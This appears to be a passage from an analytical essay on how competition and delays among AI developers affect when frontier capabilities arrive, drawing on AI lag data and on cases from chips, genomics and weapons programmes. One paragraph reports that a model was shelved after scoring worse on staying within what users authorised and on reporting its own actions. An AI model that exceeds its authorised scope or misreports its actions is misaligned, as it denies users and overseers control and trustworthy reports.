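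Developers that publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download and run the models, are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day on which each model's weights became public and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well:

| Open-weight model | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
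| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The lag then grows until the developer releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model hadn't changed. Estimates of China's position probably differ partly because people measure it at different times.

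How far open-weight models trail closed ones also depends on the skill. Mozilla estimates that Chinese models in general are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, but the gap in cybersecurity is larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scores about where closed models did six to seven months earlier. The October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, by Mantell and Stewart, gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Claude Mythos Preview. So in late October, eight months after Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had matched it. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

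Amodei gives a broader range in his essay. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Because he says "rarely more than", his range is closer to a ceiling than an average and is compatible with a gap of three or four months.

All the measured lags show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas *G* is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's next step. On the scale Raschka uses, Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337, but nobody knows when Moonshot, Kimi's developer, will reach 368. *G* equals the measured lag if both companies advance at the same steady speed, but it is longer if AI is speeding up research more at the leading company. Unreleased models add uncertainty, because a company whose released models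 match a rival's may be months ahead or behind in private.

The gap with China matters most if American companies slow down together. If they all slowed by a year and Chinese developers carried on as before, progress at the frontier would be delayed by about three months on Raschka's figure, or by at most six to 12 months on Amodei's. Lifland thinks a much longer slowdown is necessary and would therefore probably require international coordination.

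### Followers that copy or react

If the leading developer slowed, its followers would probably slow too, because they learn from it. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, saves them much of the work of producing good training examples. A new model also shows other developers what is possible, even if they never use its outputs.

Copying changes the arithmetic. Let *F* be the number of months the follower would take to catch up on its own, and *c* the number it takes by copying a released model. The gap we observe is the smaller of the two. But if the leader delays its release there is nothing to copy, so the frontier slips by

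$$\min(D,F)$$

Suppose a follower is always three months behind the leader because it copies, and would be nine months behind if it couldn't. If the leader slows by six months, the frontier slips by the full six, because the follower would take nine months without a model to copy. An estimate based only on the observed gap would put the slip at three months. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a delay by the leader would achieve nothing. This reasoning holds only if the delay also keeps the model from the follower. If the leader stops training but the follower can still learn from its existing models, the follower may keep catching up for a while.

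It isn't clear how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anthropic says it is one reason they stay so close to the frontier. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder, so Chinese companies have started to fall behind. Raschka's figures don't fit that very well, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3. But a 64-day lag is long enough to collect answers from a released model and train on them, so it doesn't show that Moonshot could have done as well without distillation.

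Rivals may also change their own speed when the leader slows. If the follower slows by *r* months in response, the slip becomes

$$\min(D,F+r)$$

where a negative *r* means that it hurries. A company that sees a chance to take the lead might hurry, and it might also win some of the leader's customers and staff. If it was already level and gains a month this way, the frontier arrives a month sooner because the leader slowed down. But a company that no longer fears losing might relax, or adopt the same precaution. The race models described earlier allow both reactions: after losing a rival, each remaining firm spends more if it commits its money at the start, and less if it pays as it goes.

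### The dispute over ChatGPT

The best-known attempt to estimate the effect of one company's move is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on November 30, 2022. In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who both worried about the risks of AI, argued online about how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought RLHF had turned an existing model into a hugely successful product and so had contributed to a race.

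Habryka said that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. He argued that people had underestimated language models and would have found out sooner or later, probably by the time GPT-4 came out. He thought it would make more sense to ask how much investment had been moved forward in time, and by how long. He also objected that if ChatGPT got credit for $10 billion, then OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and many other things deserved similar credit, and the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment.

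Habryka replied with rough figures. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how well products did. That left $50–125 billion for products to explain. A $10 billion effect would be 8 to 20 per cent of it, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano also conceded part of the adding-up objection. If influences on investment are independent, their squares add up, so a hundred influences of $10 billion each produce a typical variation of only

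$$\sqrt{100\times 10^2}=100$$

billion dollars, not a thousand billion.

Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, the two nearly agreed on how much it had grown. Under that definition, ten billion dollars was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that this could bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole effect of the ChatGPT release was one to four weeks.

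Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building advanced AI, so it would have perhaps three to five times the effect of an average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka went higher because the new investment might attract more, and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more drastically.

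The starting total may have been too high. Another participant calculated that if the four big technology companies spent $50 billion each, each could pay for about 55,000 people to work on AI, and suggested a combined total of $50 billion instead. $10 billion would be a larger share of that smaller total, so it would have a larger effect on dates.

They also disagreed about whether someone else would have made a similar product. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF, and that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built something equally good anyway. Habryka doubted it, and later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse in public. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If they were right, Bing's behavior is decent evidence that RLHF mattered to the product, but we can infer little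 from it about how soon another company would have adopted RLHF.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that a product can come out earlier without the technology behind it existing any sooner. He was responding to the claim that releasing a product some months early brings advanced AI forward by at least as many months, because investment and talent build on each other. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, because the companies already in the field had enough money to work at almost full speed until GPT-4. In his view, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned as much, and image generators such as Midjourney were also attracting investors.

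How much ChatGPT's launch mattered depends on what investors respond to. If they take time to react to excitement, and the launch set off that reaction, launching three months later would have delayed the new money by about three months. If they respond to the best capabilities they can see, the money would have arrived with GPT-4 anyway. Karnofsky expected the truth to be somewhere in between. He added that a later launch would also have delayed policymakers' attention, which might have delayed rules that slow AI down.

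This argument makes the top of Habryka's range hard to believe. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. A 16-week effect would therefore mean either that almost nothing ChatGPT set in motion would have started before GPT-4 without it, or that the early start compounded. A few weeks seems more likely, mostly because GPT-4 would have set off a similar reaction so soon anyway. If GPT-4 had been two years away, launching ChatGPT could have mattered much more.

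Investment has since grown far beyond the sums in the dispute. The four largest American spenders plan more than $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The 2023 surge fits Habryka's picture of a sudden race, but Nvidia had announced the H100, its leading AI chip that year, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Large totals also can't settle the argument, because ChatGPT's effect depends on how much earlier it made the spending happen. If spending grows by 70 per cent a year, shifting its whole path one month earlier adds about 4.5 per cent to a year's total, or roughly $30 billion in 2026.

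### Google, DeepSeek and two delays in 2026

Nobody can observe what rivals would have done without a developer's launch or delay, and rivals always had other reasons to speed up or slow down. The closest substitute for a control group is a schedule that a rival published before the launch or delay.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a rival changing its release plans. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had let only limited groups try it. Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and it opened Bard to the public in March 2023. The capability already existed, so this was mainly a change of release date. Development may have changed too, because in April Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Any gain would not have moved the frontier immediately, since Google was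 behind OpenAI. It could have mattered later, for example in November 2025, when Google was the first to score 153 on Epoch's index, but three years of other decisions also affected when Google reached that score.

The American reaction to DeepSeek was more dramatic in the stock market than in the laboratories. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 was 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. Even so, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, and Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but it had announced in December that it planned to do so around the end of January. It may have brought other releases forward.

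There is little sign that DeepSeek changed when American companies developed new capabilities. Microsoft announced its $80 billion plan for AI data centres that January, before R1 came out. The largest companies raised their spending during the year, but they had already been doing so. Epoch's capability trend also shows no obvious bend at that point. DeepSeek's success probably moved some American release dates by weeks, and any effect on development was too small or too gradual to see.

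By contrast, Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for safety reasons. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of what users had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

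OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had the model's capabilities internally by September. Cancelling the release didn't undo that development, though the failures may have given staff extra work before GPT-6.2 Astra was ready. Whether the cancellation delayed the public frontier, and by how much, depends on how capable the model was. If it was as good as Fable 5.2, the public had to wait until November 9 for that level of capability, between nine days and about six weeks longer than planned. If it was no better than GPT-6 Astra, which people could already use, there was no delay.

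Rivals don't seem to have slowed down or sped up because of OpenAI's decision. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, two days after OpenAI's confirmation, and released it to the public on October 13. It must have prepared the model well before then, though it could have adjusted the public date. The model scored 166 on Epoch's index, three points below the leaders, so it didn't advance the frontier. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 advanced it in November, but no public evidence connects its timing to OpenAI's decision.

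Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. This will probably delay the release too, but that depends on how long the remaining work takes. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary. If rivals keep their schedules, a simple calculation gives almost no delay at the frontier, because OpenAI is roughly level with Anthropic. Lifland's estimate is also small, at two to three days, but that is because Anthropic's other research continues.

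One reader of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake delay would be risky after such a public statement, because someone would probably blow the whistle. Without the original training schedule, outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks is extra.

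Amodei announced the delay only on November 30, so it is too early to see how rivals have responded. The commenter who described the effects of distillation also says OpenAI had to slow by a similar amount in the autumn because of its own safety problems. If both leaders lost six weeks, the frontier could be delayed by more than if only one had slowed, but by no more than the next developer's lag behind them. The next developer may be Google, and its lag may be short, since Artificial Analysis rated Gemini 4 Carbon slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in November.

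Amodei expects companies to copy each other's precautions. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the arithmetic, *r* is positive when a rival copies a delay, so the delay can push back the frontier even when the two companies are level.

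Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also leads others to race when it races ahead. Amodei accepts that a company can still influence others' practices from second place, though less strongly. If Anthropic's delay does lead rivals to delay, the evidence would be a rival's training run that starts later than planned, but companies seldom publish those plans.

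## What other industries and sciences show about rivalry and speed

As with AI, nobody can observe what would have happened in an older industry without a particular competitor, but economists can estimate it from decades of prices, patents and product tests.

### Intel without AMD

Between 1993 and 2004, Intel and AMD made about 95 per cent of the processors in personal computers. They licensed each other's technology, so neither stayed far ahead for long, and performance doubled about every seven quarters. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated what would have happened if AMD had never existed. In their model, companies choose prices and research spending each quarter, and customers decide whether to replace the processor they own or wait for a better one. They fitted the model to the real prices, sales and rates of improvement, and then removed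 AMD:

| Who makes processors | Research spending per quarter | Steps forward per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 0.599 |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 0.624 |
| A planner maximising the benefit to everyone | $6,672 million | 0.869 |

Without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2 per cent faster, so ten years of progress would have taken about nine years and seven months. Processors would also have cost about 50 per cent more.

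A monopolist that sells processors has a reason to improve its chips quickly, because processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82 per cent of PC purchases were replacements, so Intel competed mainly with chips it had already sold, and it had to offer a clearly better chip to make another sale. Without AMD holding prices down, Intel would also have earned more from each improvement.

The size of the difference matters as much as its direction. Intel alone spends twice as much as the two companies together and gets only 4 per cent more speed. The comparison is a little unfair to the monopolist, since two companies can save money by copying each other. But even the planner, who spends four times as much as the monopolist, gets only 39 per cent more speed. If AI research is similar, rivalry could raise spending a lot without making advances arrive much sooner.

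The finding that a monopolist innovates faster is less likely to apply to AI. Goettler and Gordon found that competition speeds up innovation when new customers arrive quickly enough, or when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. AI has many new customers, and some pay a lot for the best model. In the simulations, innovation is 11 per cent faster than under a monopoly when two equally capable companies compete and benefit from copying about 40 per cent as much as in the real industry. With no copying at all, one company eventually falls so far behind that it gives up, and the other then puts less effort into innovation.

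Customers rent AI models instead of owning them, and it isn't clear how this affects the speed of innovation. An AI monopolist would collect subscriptions even if it never improved its model, so it seems to lack Intel's reason to hurry, which was the need to sell new processors to people who already owned one. But when the simulated processors lost quality faster, innovation slowed more with two companies than with one. The simulations stop at a loss of 20 per cent a quarter, so they don't cover anything like a monthly subscription.

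Later history is less favourable to the monopolist. After the period the study covers, AMD fell well behind, and for about ten years Intel's mainstream desktop processors had at most four cores, the units that do the computing. AMD launched an eight-core processor in March 2017, and Intel offered six cores that October and eight a year later. Intel had already sold chips with more cores at higher prices, so AMD mainly changed what ordinary customers could buy. Intel also had manufacturing problems in those years that had little to do with AMD.

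### Mergers among hard-disk makers

Hard disks are a better test of whether an industry advances faster with more competitors. About a dozen companies made them in 1996, but only three remained 20 years later, mostly because of mergers. People in the industry disagreed about why the companies merged. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2019), one executive said the industry had to pool its talent to make further breakthroughs, which is the fixed-pool argument. Another said most mergers were "to kill competitors", because buying them was cheaper.

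Igami and Uetake modeled when companies merge, innovate, enter or leave, and used the model to simulate different merger rules. The actual rule was, in effect, to block mergers once only three companies remained.

| Rule | Average number of companies | Innovations | Average technology level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow mergers down to one company | 5.80 | 45.5 | 13.62 |
| Block mergers at three companies | 6.24 | 48.8 | 13.73 |
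| Block mergers at six companies | 6.46 | 50.5 | 13.75 |

Allowing a monopoly reduces the number of innovations by 7 per cent but lowers the technology level at the frontier by less than 1 per cent. This is probably because many of the lost innovations would have come from companies catching up, so they wouldn't have moved the frontier. The same could easily happen in AI, where a merger might lead to many fewer model releases but delay few advances at the frontier.

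Even the loosest rule leaves nearly six companies on average over the period, so these averages aren't a comparison of one company with six. Strict rules also do less than they seem to, because blocking mergers at six companies instead of three prevents about 1.5 mergers, but about 1.4 more companies leave the industry in other ways. Igami and Uetake write elsewhere that a regulator who blocks mergers still can't stop weaker companies from going bankrupt. They find a "plateau-shaped" relation between competition and innovation, in which the first few rivals raise the incentive to innovate and further ones add little. In the race models described earlier, the gains from each extra developer also shrink, though for a different reason.

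### The inverted U

A more famous study covers many industries at once. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, matched the patents of 311 British companies in 17 industries to their accounts from 1973 to 1994. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition, *c*, as one minus the average profit margin, so 0.95 means that companies kept about 5 per cent of their revenue as profit, after financing costs. The curve that they fitted is

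$$\text{patents}\propto e^{387.46c-204.55c^2}$$

As competition increases and margins shrink, patenting rises, peaks at a margin of about 5 per cent and then falls. On this curve, an industry with a margin of 10 per cent produces over a third fewer patents than it would at the peak, and one with no margin produces about 44 per cent fewer. The peak lies close to the median industry, so more competition would have increased patenting in about half of the industries and reduced it in the rest.

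Aghion and colleagues explain the shape by how close the competitors are. When two companies have equally good technology, competition on price leaves both with little profit. Getting one step ahead is then worth a lot, and more so when competition is fiercer. But a company that is behind can only expect to draw level and share those small profits, so fierce competition discourages it from catching up. As competition increases, more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower, and eventually this outweighs the extra effort in industries where companies are level.

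Innovation could also affect competition, because a successful inventor may drive others out. To account for this, the researchers used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape.

Later tests have given mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, review studies that found the same shape in countries including Switzerland, France and South Africa. But Hashmi found a negative relationship in American data, and Beneito and colleagues found a positive one in Spanish data. Correa found that competition was associated with more innovation in the British data only until 1982, when the United States created a new patent court, with no relationship afterwards.

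Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up "reasonably well" and that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Griffith worked on the original study, so their assessment isn't independent. The statistician Andrew Gelman, an outsider, reanalysed the data with different methods in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025). He found a probability of over 99 per cent that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, but only on the assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry. That is a strong assumption for a group that includes both leather and telecommunications. Gelman also remained worried about whether patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition.

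We can't use the curve to judge whether AI has too much or too little competition, since profit margins mean little for companies investing far ahead of their revenue. The explanation behind the curve is more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level, so rivalry should push both to hurry. Companies further behind might give up, which would barely slow progress at the frontier at first. xAI may be an example, as it has rented a whole data centre to Anthropic. But Meta is also behind and is spending more.

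The review also describes two studies of government action against market power. The break-up of the American telephone monopoly AT&T led to substantially more innovation. But American companies innovated more while they belonged to illegal cartels than after prosecutors broke up the cartels, apparently because high prices gave them money for research. Frontier AI is so expensive that income from high prices could matter there too, though for now investors seem willing to provide the money that customers don't.

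### A laboratory test

Experimenters can assign competition to people at random, which governments don't do with industries. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion and other colleagues had students act as companies. The students chose how much to invest for a chance of moving one step up a technology ladder. The experimenters made competition stronger by cutting what two players earned when they were on the same step.

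Stronger competition made players who were level invest more. It made players who were behind invest less, especially when the game was short. Pairs also spent less of their time level. All three results match the theory behind the inverted U.

The experiment is good evidence that the incentives work as the theory describes, because only the payoffs differed between the groups. But it is poor evidence about when AI advances would arrive. The students played for small sums and didn't have to find investors or wait two years for a memory-chip factory. The rules also fixed how much progress an investment would produce, while the main dispute about AI is whether extra investment produces extra progress.

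### Races to publish

Scientists compete to be first, usually without a market to reward them. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) compared contested projects in structural biology with less contested ones, using a shared database that records dates and objective measures of quality for each protein structure. They used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60 per cent more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th.

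Promising proteins might be harder or easier to work on than others. To account for this, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded consortia, whose job was to map as many proteins as possible and which published papers on only about a fifth of them. Relative to the pattern in the consortia, competition cut the time ordinary laboratories took to finish promising projects by over four months, or about 20 per cent, and lowered the quality of the results by 0.4 standard deviations.

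In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results. Those told that a competitor was very unlikely expected to need another 17 months to submit a paper, while those told that one was very likely expected to need 11. Researchers in every other field surveyed, from ecology to optics, also said they would hurry.

Competitors can hurry to be first even when coming second still brings a reward. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. A company whose AI model comes second can likewise still sell it.

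The four months come from the last stage of a project, between collecting the data and depositing the structure. In AI, this is closer to the time between training a model and releasing it than to the time it takes to develop a new capability. A group can also be quick without racing. The consortia deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, mostly because they didn't wait to write a paper.

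Racing can even delay the result that people want. In an example from Hill and Stein, a careful biologist needs a year to get a sharp picture of a protein, and a hurried one gets a blurred picture in six months. Improving the blurred picture means growing new crystals and starting almost from scratch, which takes another year, so the race delays the sharp picture by six months. That delay may matter for designing drugs, since about 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed a proposed quality threshold for that use. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total.

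An AI company that rushes a model can often improve it with further training instead of starting again. A flawed pretraining run would be a closer match for rushed work that has to be redone. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might be another, if haste caused the failures, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### The human genome

The race to read the human genome is an unusually clear case of a rival arriving partway through. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding for the public project. That autumn the public project moved its finishing date up to 2003 and added a rough draft due in 2001, and a few months later it moved the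 draft up to spring 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

So the finished genome came two years ahead of the old plan, and a usable draft came even earlier. Celera deserves only part of the credit. Its parent company made a new, much faster sequencing machine and sold it to both sides, and the public project would surely have bought such machines without a rival. Two of the project's leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had argued for a faster schedule in the mid-1990s. But the extra money and the new dates came so soon after Venter's announcement that Celera probably saved at least a few months, and perhaps more than a year.

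The draft genome partly reflected a looser standard for what counted as finished. It still had about 150,000 gaps, and filling most of them took nearly three more years. Celera, whose competition hurried the public project, also depended on the data that the project's laboratories posted online every day.

### When the rival was missing

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a country can race against a rival that isn't competing. American and British scientists started work because they feared a German bomb, but German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt the huge industrial effort that a bomb would need. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States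 tested its first bomb in July.

The Manhattan Project didn't slow down when its German rival disappeared, because by then it also served the war against Japan and the government had already paid for the factories. The date of the first bomb depended mostly on how quickly those factories could produce uranium and plutonium, and on a difficult bomb design. Rivalry still affected the date, since without the fear of Germany the United States would hardly have built such factories in the middle of a war.

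The hydrogen bomb shows a different limit. American scientists had discussed it since the war, but work was slow until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Five months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Nobody had a design that would work until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in early 1951, and the first test followed in November 1952. Rivalry brought money and staff within months. Putting more people on the problem may also have led to the design sooner, but it could not guarantee one by a particular date.

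In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy set the goal of beating this rival to a Moon landing. The Apollo programme's budget peaked at about $3 billion in 1966, then fell to $2 billion in 1969 and $0.9 billion in 1971. It began to fall because engineers had finished much of the expensive development and the government also needed money for the Vietnam War. A fading Soviet challenge doesn't explain the timing very well, because the budget was already falling in 1968, when American officials still worried that Soviet cosmonauts would fly around the Moon first. That worry was one reason they sent Apollo 8 there that December.

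Events after the first Moon landing are better evidence. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings, although it had already paid for much of the equipment. The race was won, and too few people in government wanted more flights to the Moon. Apollo had little use beyond the race, unlike the atomic bomb, which still had a use after its first rival disappeared. AI has paying customers, so it would probably lose less of its funding than Apollo did if competition faded.

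### Which cases resemble AI

AI developers are close together, and they depend on inputs that suppliers can increase only slowly. The other cases compare as follows:

| Case | Could inputs grow quickly? | Were rivals close? | Likely effect of rivalry on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC processors | Research budgets could | Yes | Small, possibly a slowdown |
| Hard disks | Apparently not, as specialists were scarce | Yes | Small beyond the first few companies |
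| Protein structures | Not by much late in a project | Yes, on promising proteins | Months sooner, but worse |
| Human genome | Yes, with money and new machines | Yes | Months to about two years sooner |
| Atomic bomb | Yes, at enormous cost | No, but people believed so | Probably years sooner |
| Apollo | Yes, until the mid-1960s | Yes, for most of the 1960s | Probably years sooner |

Rivalry had the largest effects where a government or charity responded to a rival by paying for inputs that nobody else would have bought on that scale. Those efforts also had a definite goal, and engineers or scientists had a fair idea of how to reach it. The effects were smaller where companies already had customers and research budgets, as frontier AI companies do now. AI in 2015 or 2020 looked more like the first group, since few people would have paid for a giant data centre without some fear of being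 late.

No case matches AI on both counts the whole time. While the memory shortage lasts, protein research is probably the best guide, because rivals can speed up the final stages more easily than they can get more equipment. If new memory factories open in 2028, the genome race becomes a better comparison. In that race, Celera's challenge had an effect within two years partly because both sides could buy as many of the new machines as they could pay for, which AI companies can't yet do with chips.

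## Whether a delay would be made up afterwards

After a delay to the frontier, overhang could let developers recover some of the lost time. People usually raise this as an objection to a pause in AI development, but it might also apply to a world with less rivalry.

### Chips and ideas

Hardware overhang builds up when chips get better and more plentiful while something restrains training. Once the restraint ends, developers can train a model much larger than their last one. Algorithmic overhang builds up when researchers find better methods in small experiments but can't use them in a large model, or when nobody tries to get the most out of existing models. Chain-of-thought prompting is an example if Conjecture is right that developers left it unused for years. Christiano disagreed, saying the technique caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay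 made almost no difference.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions are met. First, the limit has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way round it. Second, capabilities have to be able to return to roughly the path they would have followed without the limit. A limit might end suddenly if the law imposing it expired, a court struck it down, or an advance in another country frightened the government into repealing it.

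Whether capabilities can return to their old path after a delay depends on what makes models better. If models improve almost entirely because of chips and general know-how, a developer that stops for two years will be back on the old path soon after it resumes. If developers mainly learn to build each model by building the one before, they will resume at the old speed and stay two years behind. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been.

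Frontier models also help to pay for and build their successors. They bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce data on how people use them, and help with research. A developer with no new models loses some of these benefits, so it is less likely to make up the delay fully. Of these, the help with research probably matters most now. If AI caused most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, a freeze on new models would hold back that acceleration too. But frightening new capabilities can also lead the public or governments to oppose AI, and a delay would postpone that opposition.

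### Three years without training

Suppose every developer stops training new models for three years. Suppose also that the compute a dollar buys rises by 1.4 times a year, slightly faster than the 30 per cent that AI chips have averaged. When training resumes, a fixed budget buys

$$1.4^3\approx 2.7$$

times as much compute as before. But training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, which would have made them 64 times as large after three years. Cheaper compute accounts for only a small part of that growth. To produce the rest, developers had to increase their budgets almost threefold every year. With a fixed budget, they resume with as much compute as the old trend would have given them after nine months, so they are still 27 months behind.

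Developers may recover more of the delay through better methods. Suppose again that half of progress comes from training compute and half from methods. If methods improve at full speed during the freeze, developers recover about 22 of the 36 months, leaving a lasting delay of about 14 months. If methods improve at only half speed, because nobody can test them in large models, the lasting delay is about 23 months. To recover everything at once, they would also need budgets more than 20 times as large and enough chips to buy.

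In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter reached a much higher figure for a three-year pause, 64 times as much compute for the same money. (It equals the growth in training runs only by coincidence.) The commenter noted that one of Nvidia's gaming graphics cards, the RTX 4090, was four times as good at running AI models as the 3090 before it, and assumed three more such steps in three years. But the 3090 came out in September 2020, the 4090 in October 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, so a new generation takes about 26 months. The result depends mostly on this assumption:

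| Assumption about chips | Compute per dollar after three years |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 2.3 times |
| Rises 1.4 times a year | 2.7 times |
| Rises fourfold every 26 months | 7 times |
| Rises fourfold every year | 64 times |

The commenter then assumed that methods would improve at least as fast as chips, which gives another factor of 64, and that the amount companies were willing to spend would double each year, which gives a factor of eight. The three factors multiply to about 32,000. Even if all this were right, models after the pause would be no better than without one, because the improvement would come in one jump instead of over three years.

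### Christiano's half-year

In a related argument, Christiano suggested in 2023 that if AI had looked a year more advanced at the time, very powerful AI might arrive only half a year sooner. This is because progress also depends on slower processes, such as building up investment, making better chips, training people and developing products. Impressive AI speeds these up, but not by a whole year.

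An advance of this kind takes away a year with today's weaker models and adds half a year with stronger ones. Christiano thought later time was worth more, because people spend more on safety as the danger gets closer, and their research is more useful when they can study more dangerous models. If a later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the half year gained makes up for the year lost.

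The half-year is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If the end comes *h* years sooner and a later year is worth *v* times as much as a year now, the net gain, measured in present years, is

$$(1-h)v-1$$

If *h* is 0.5, the advance breaks even when *v* is 2. If *h* is 0.75, *v* has to be 4. If *h* is 1, as in the exponential model discussed earlier, the advance can never break even.

The same argument applies to delays. If *h* is 0.5, a year's delay today postpones very powerful AI by only half a year, because the slower processes continue in the meantime.

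Christiano thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. The field might then have reached its 2023 level in 2018 and moved more slowly afterwards, since researchers would already have found the easy improvements. But he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around 2020, when GPT-3 came out. By 2023 he considered it a net harm, though smaller than it looked. He also thought it fairly likely that he would change his mind later, if good safety research turned out to need stronger models than those of 2023.

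Conjecture replied that getting more out of existing models is hard to distinguish from discovering new capabilities, and so pushes the whole field forward. Another commenter argued that using up an overhang early is clearly good only if it would almost certainly be used up anyway and doing so doesn't affect later progress. The commenter imagined a button that would complete half of the remaining research at once, after which everyone would stop work until the date when that research would otherwise have been finished. Pressing it would not make later advances arrive any sooner. In reality nobody stops, and the advance may attract more money and lead to further ideas.

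That objection is stronger now than it was in 2023. When AI does more of the research, a more capable model speeds up work on its successors, which pushes *h* towards 1. There may also be little time left for slower processes to make up for a delay.

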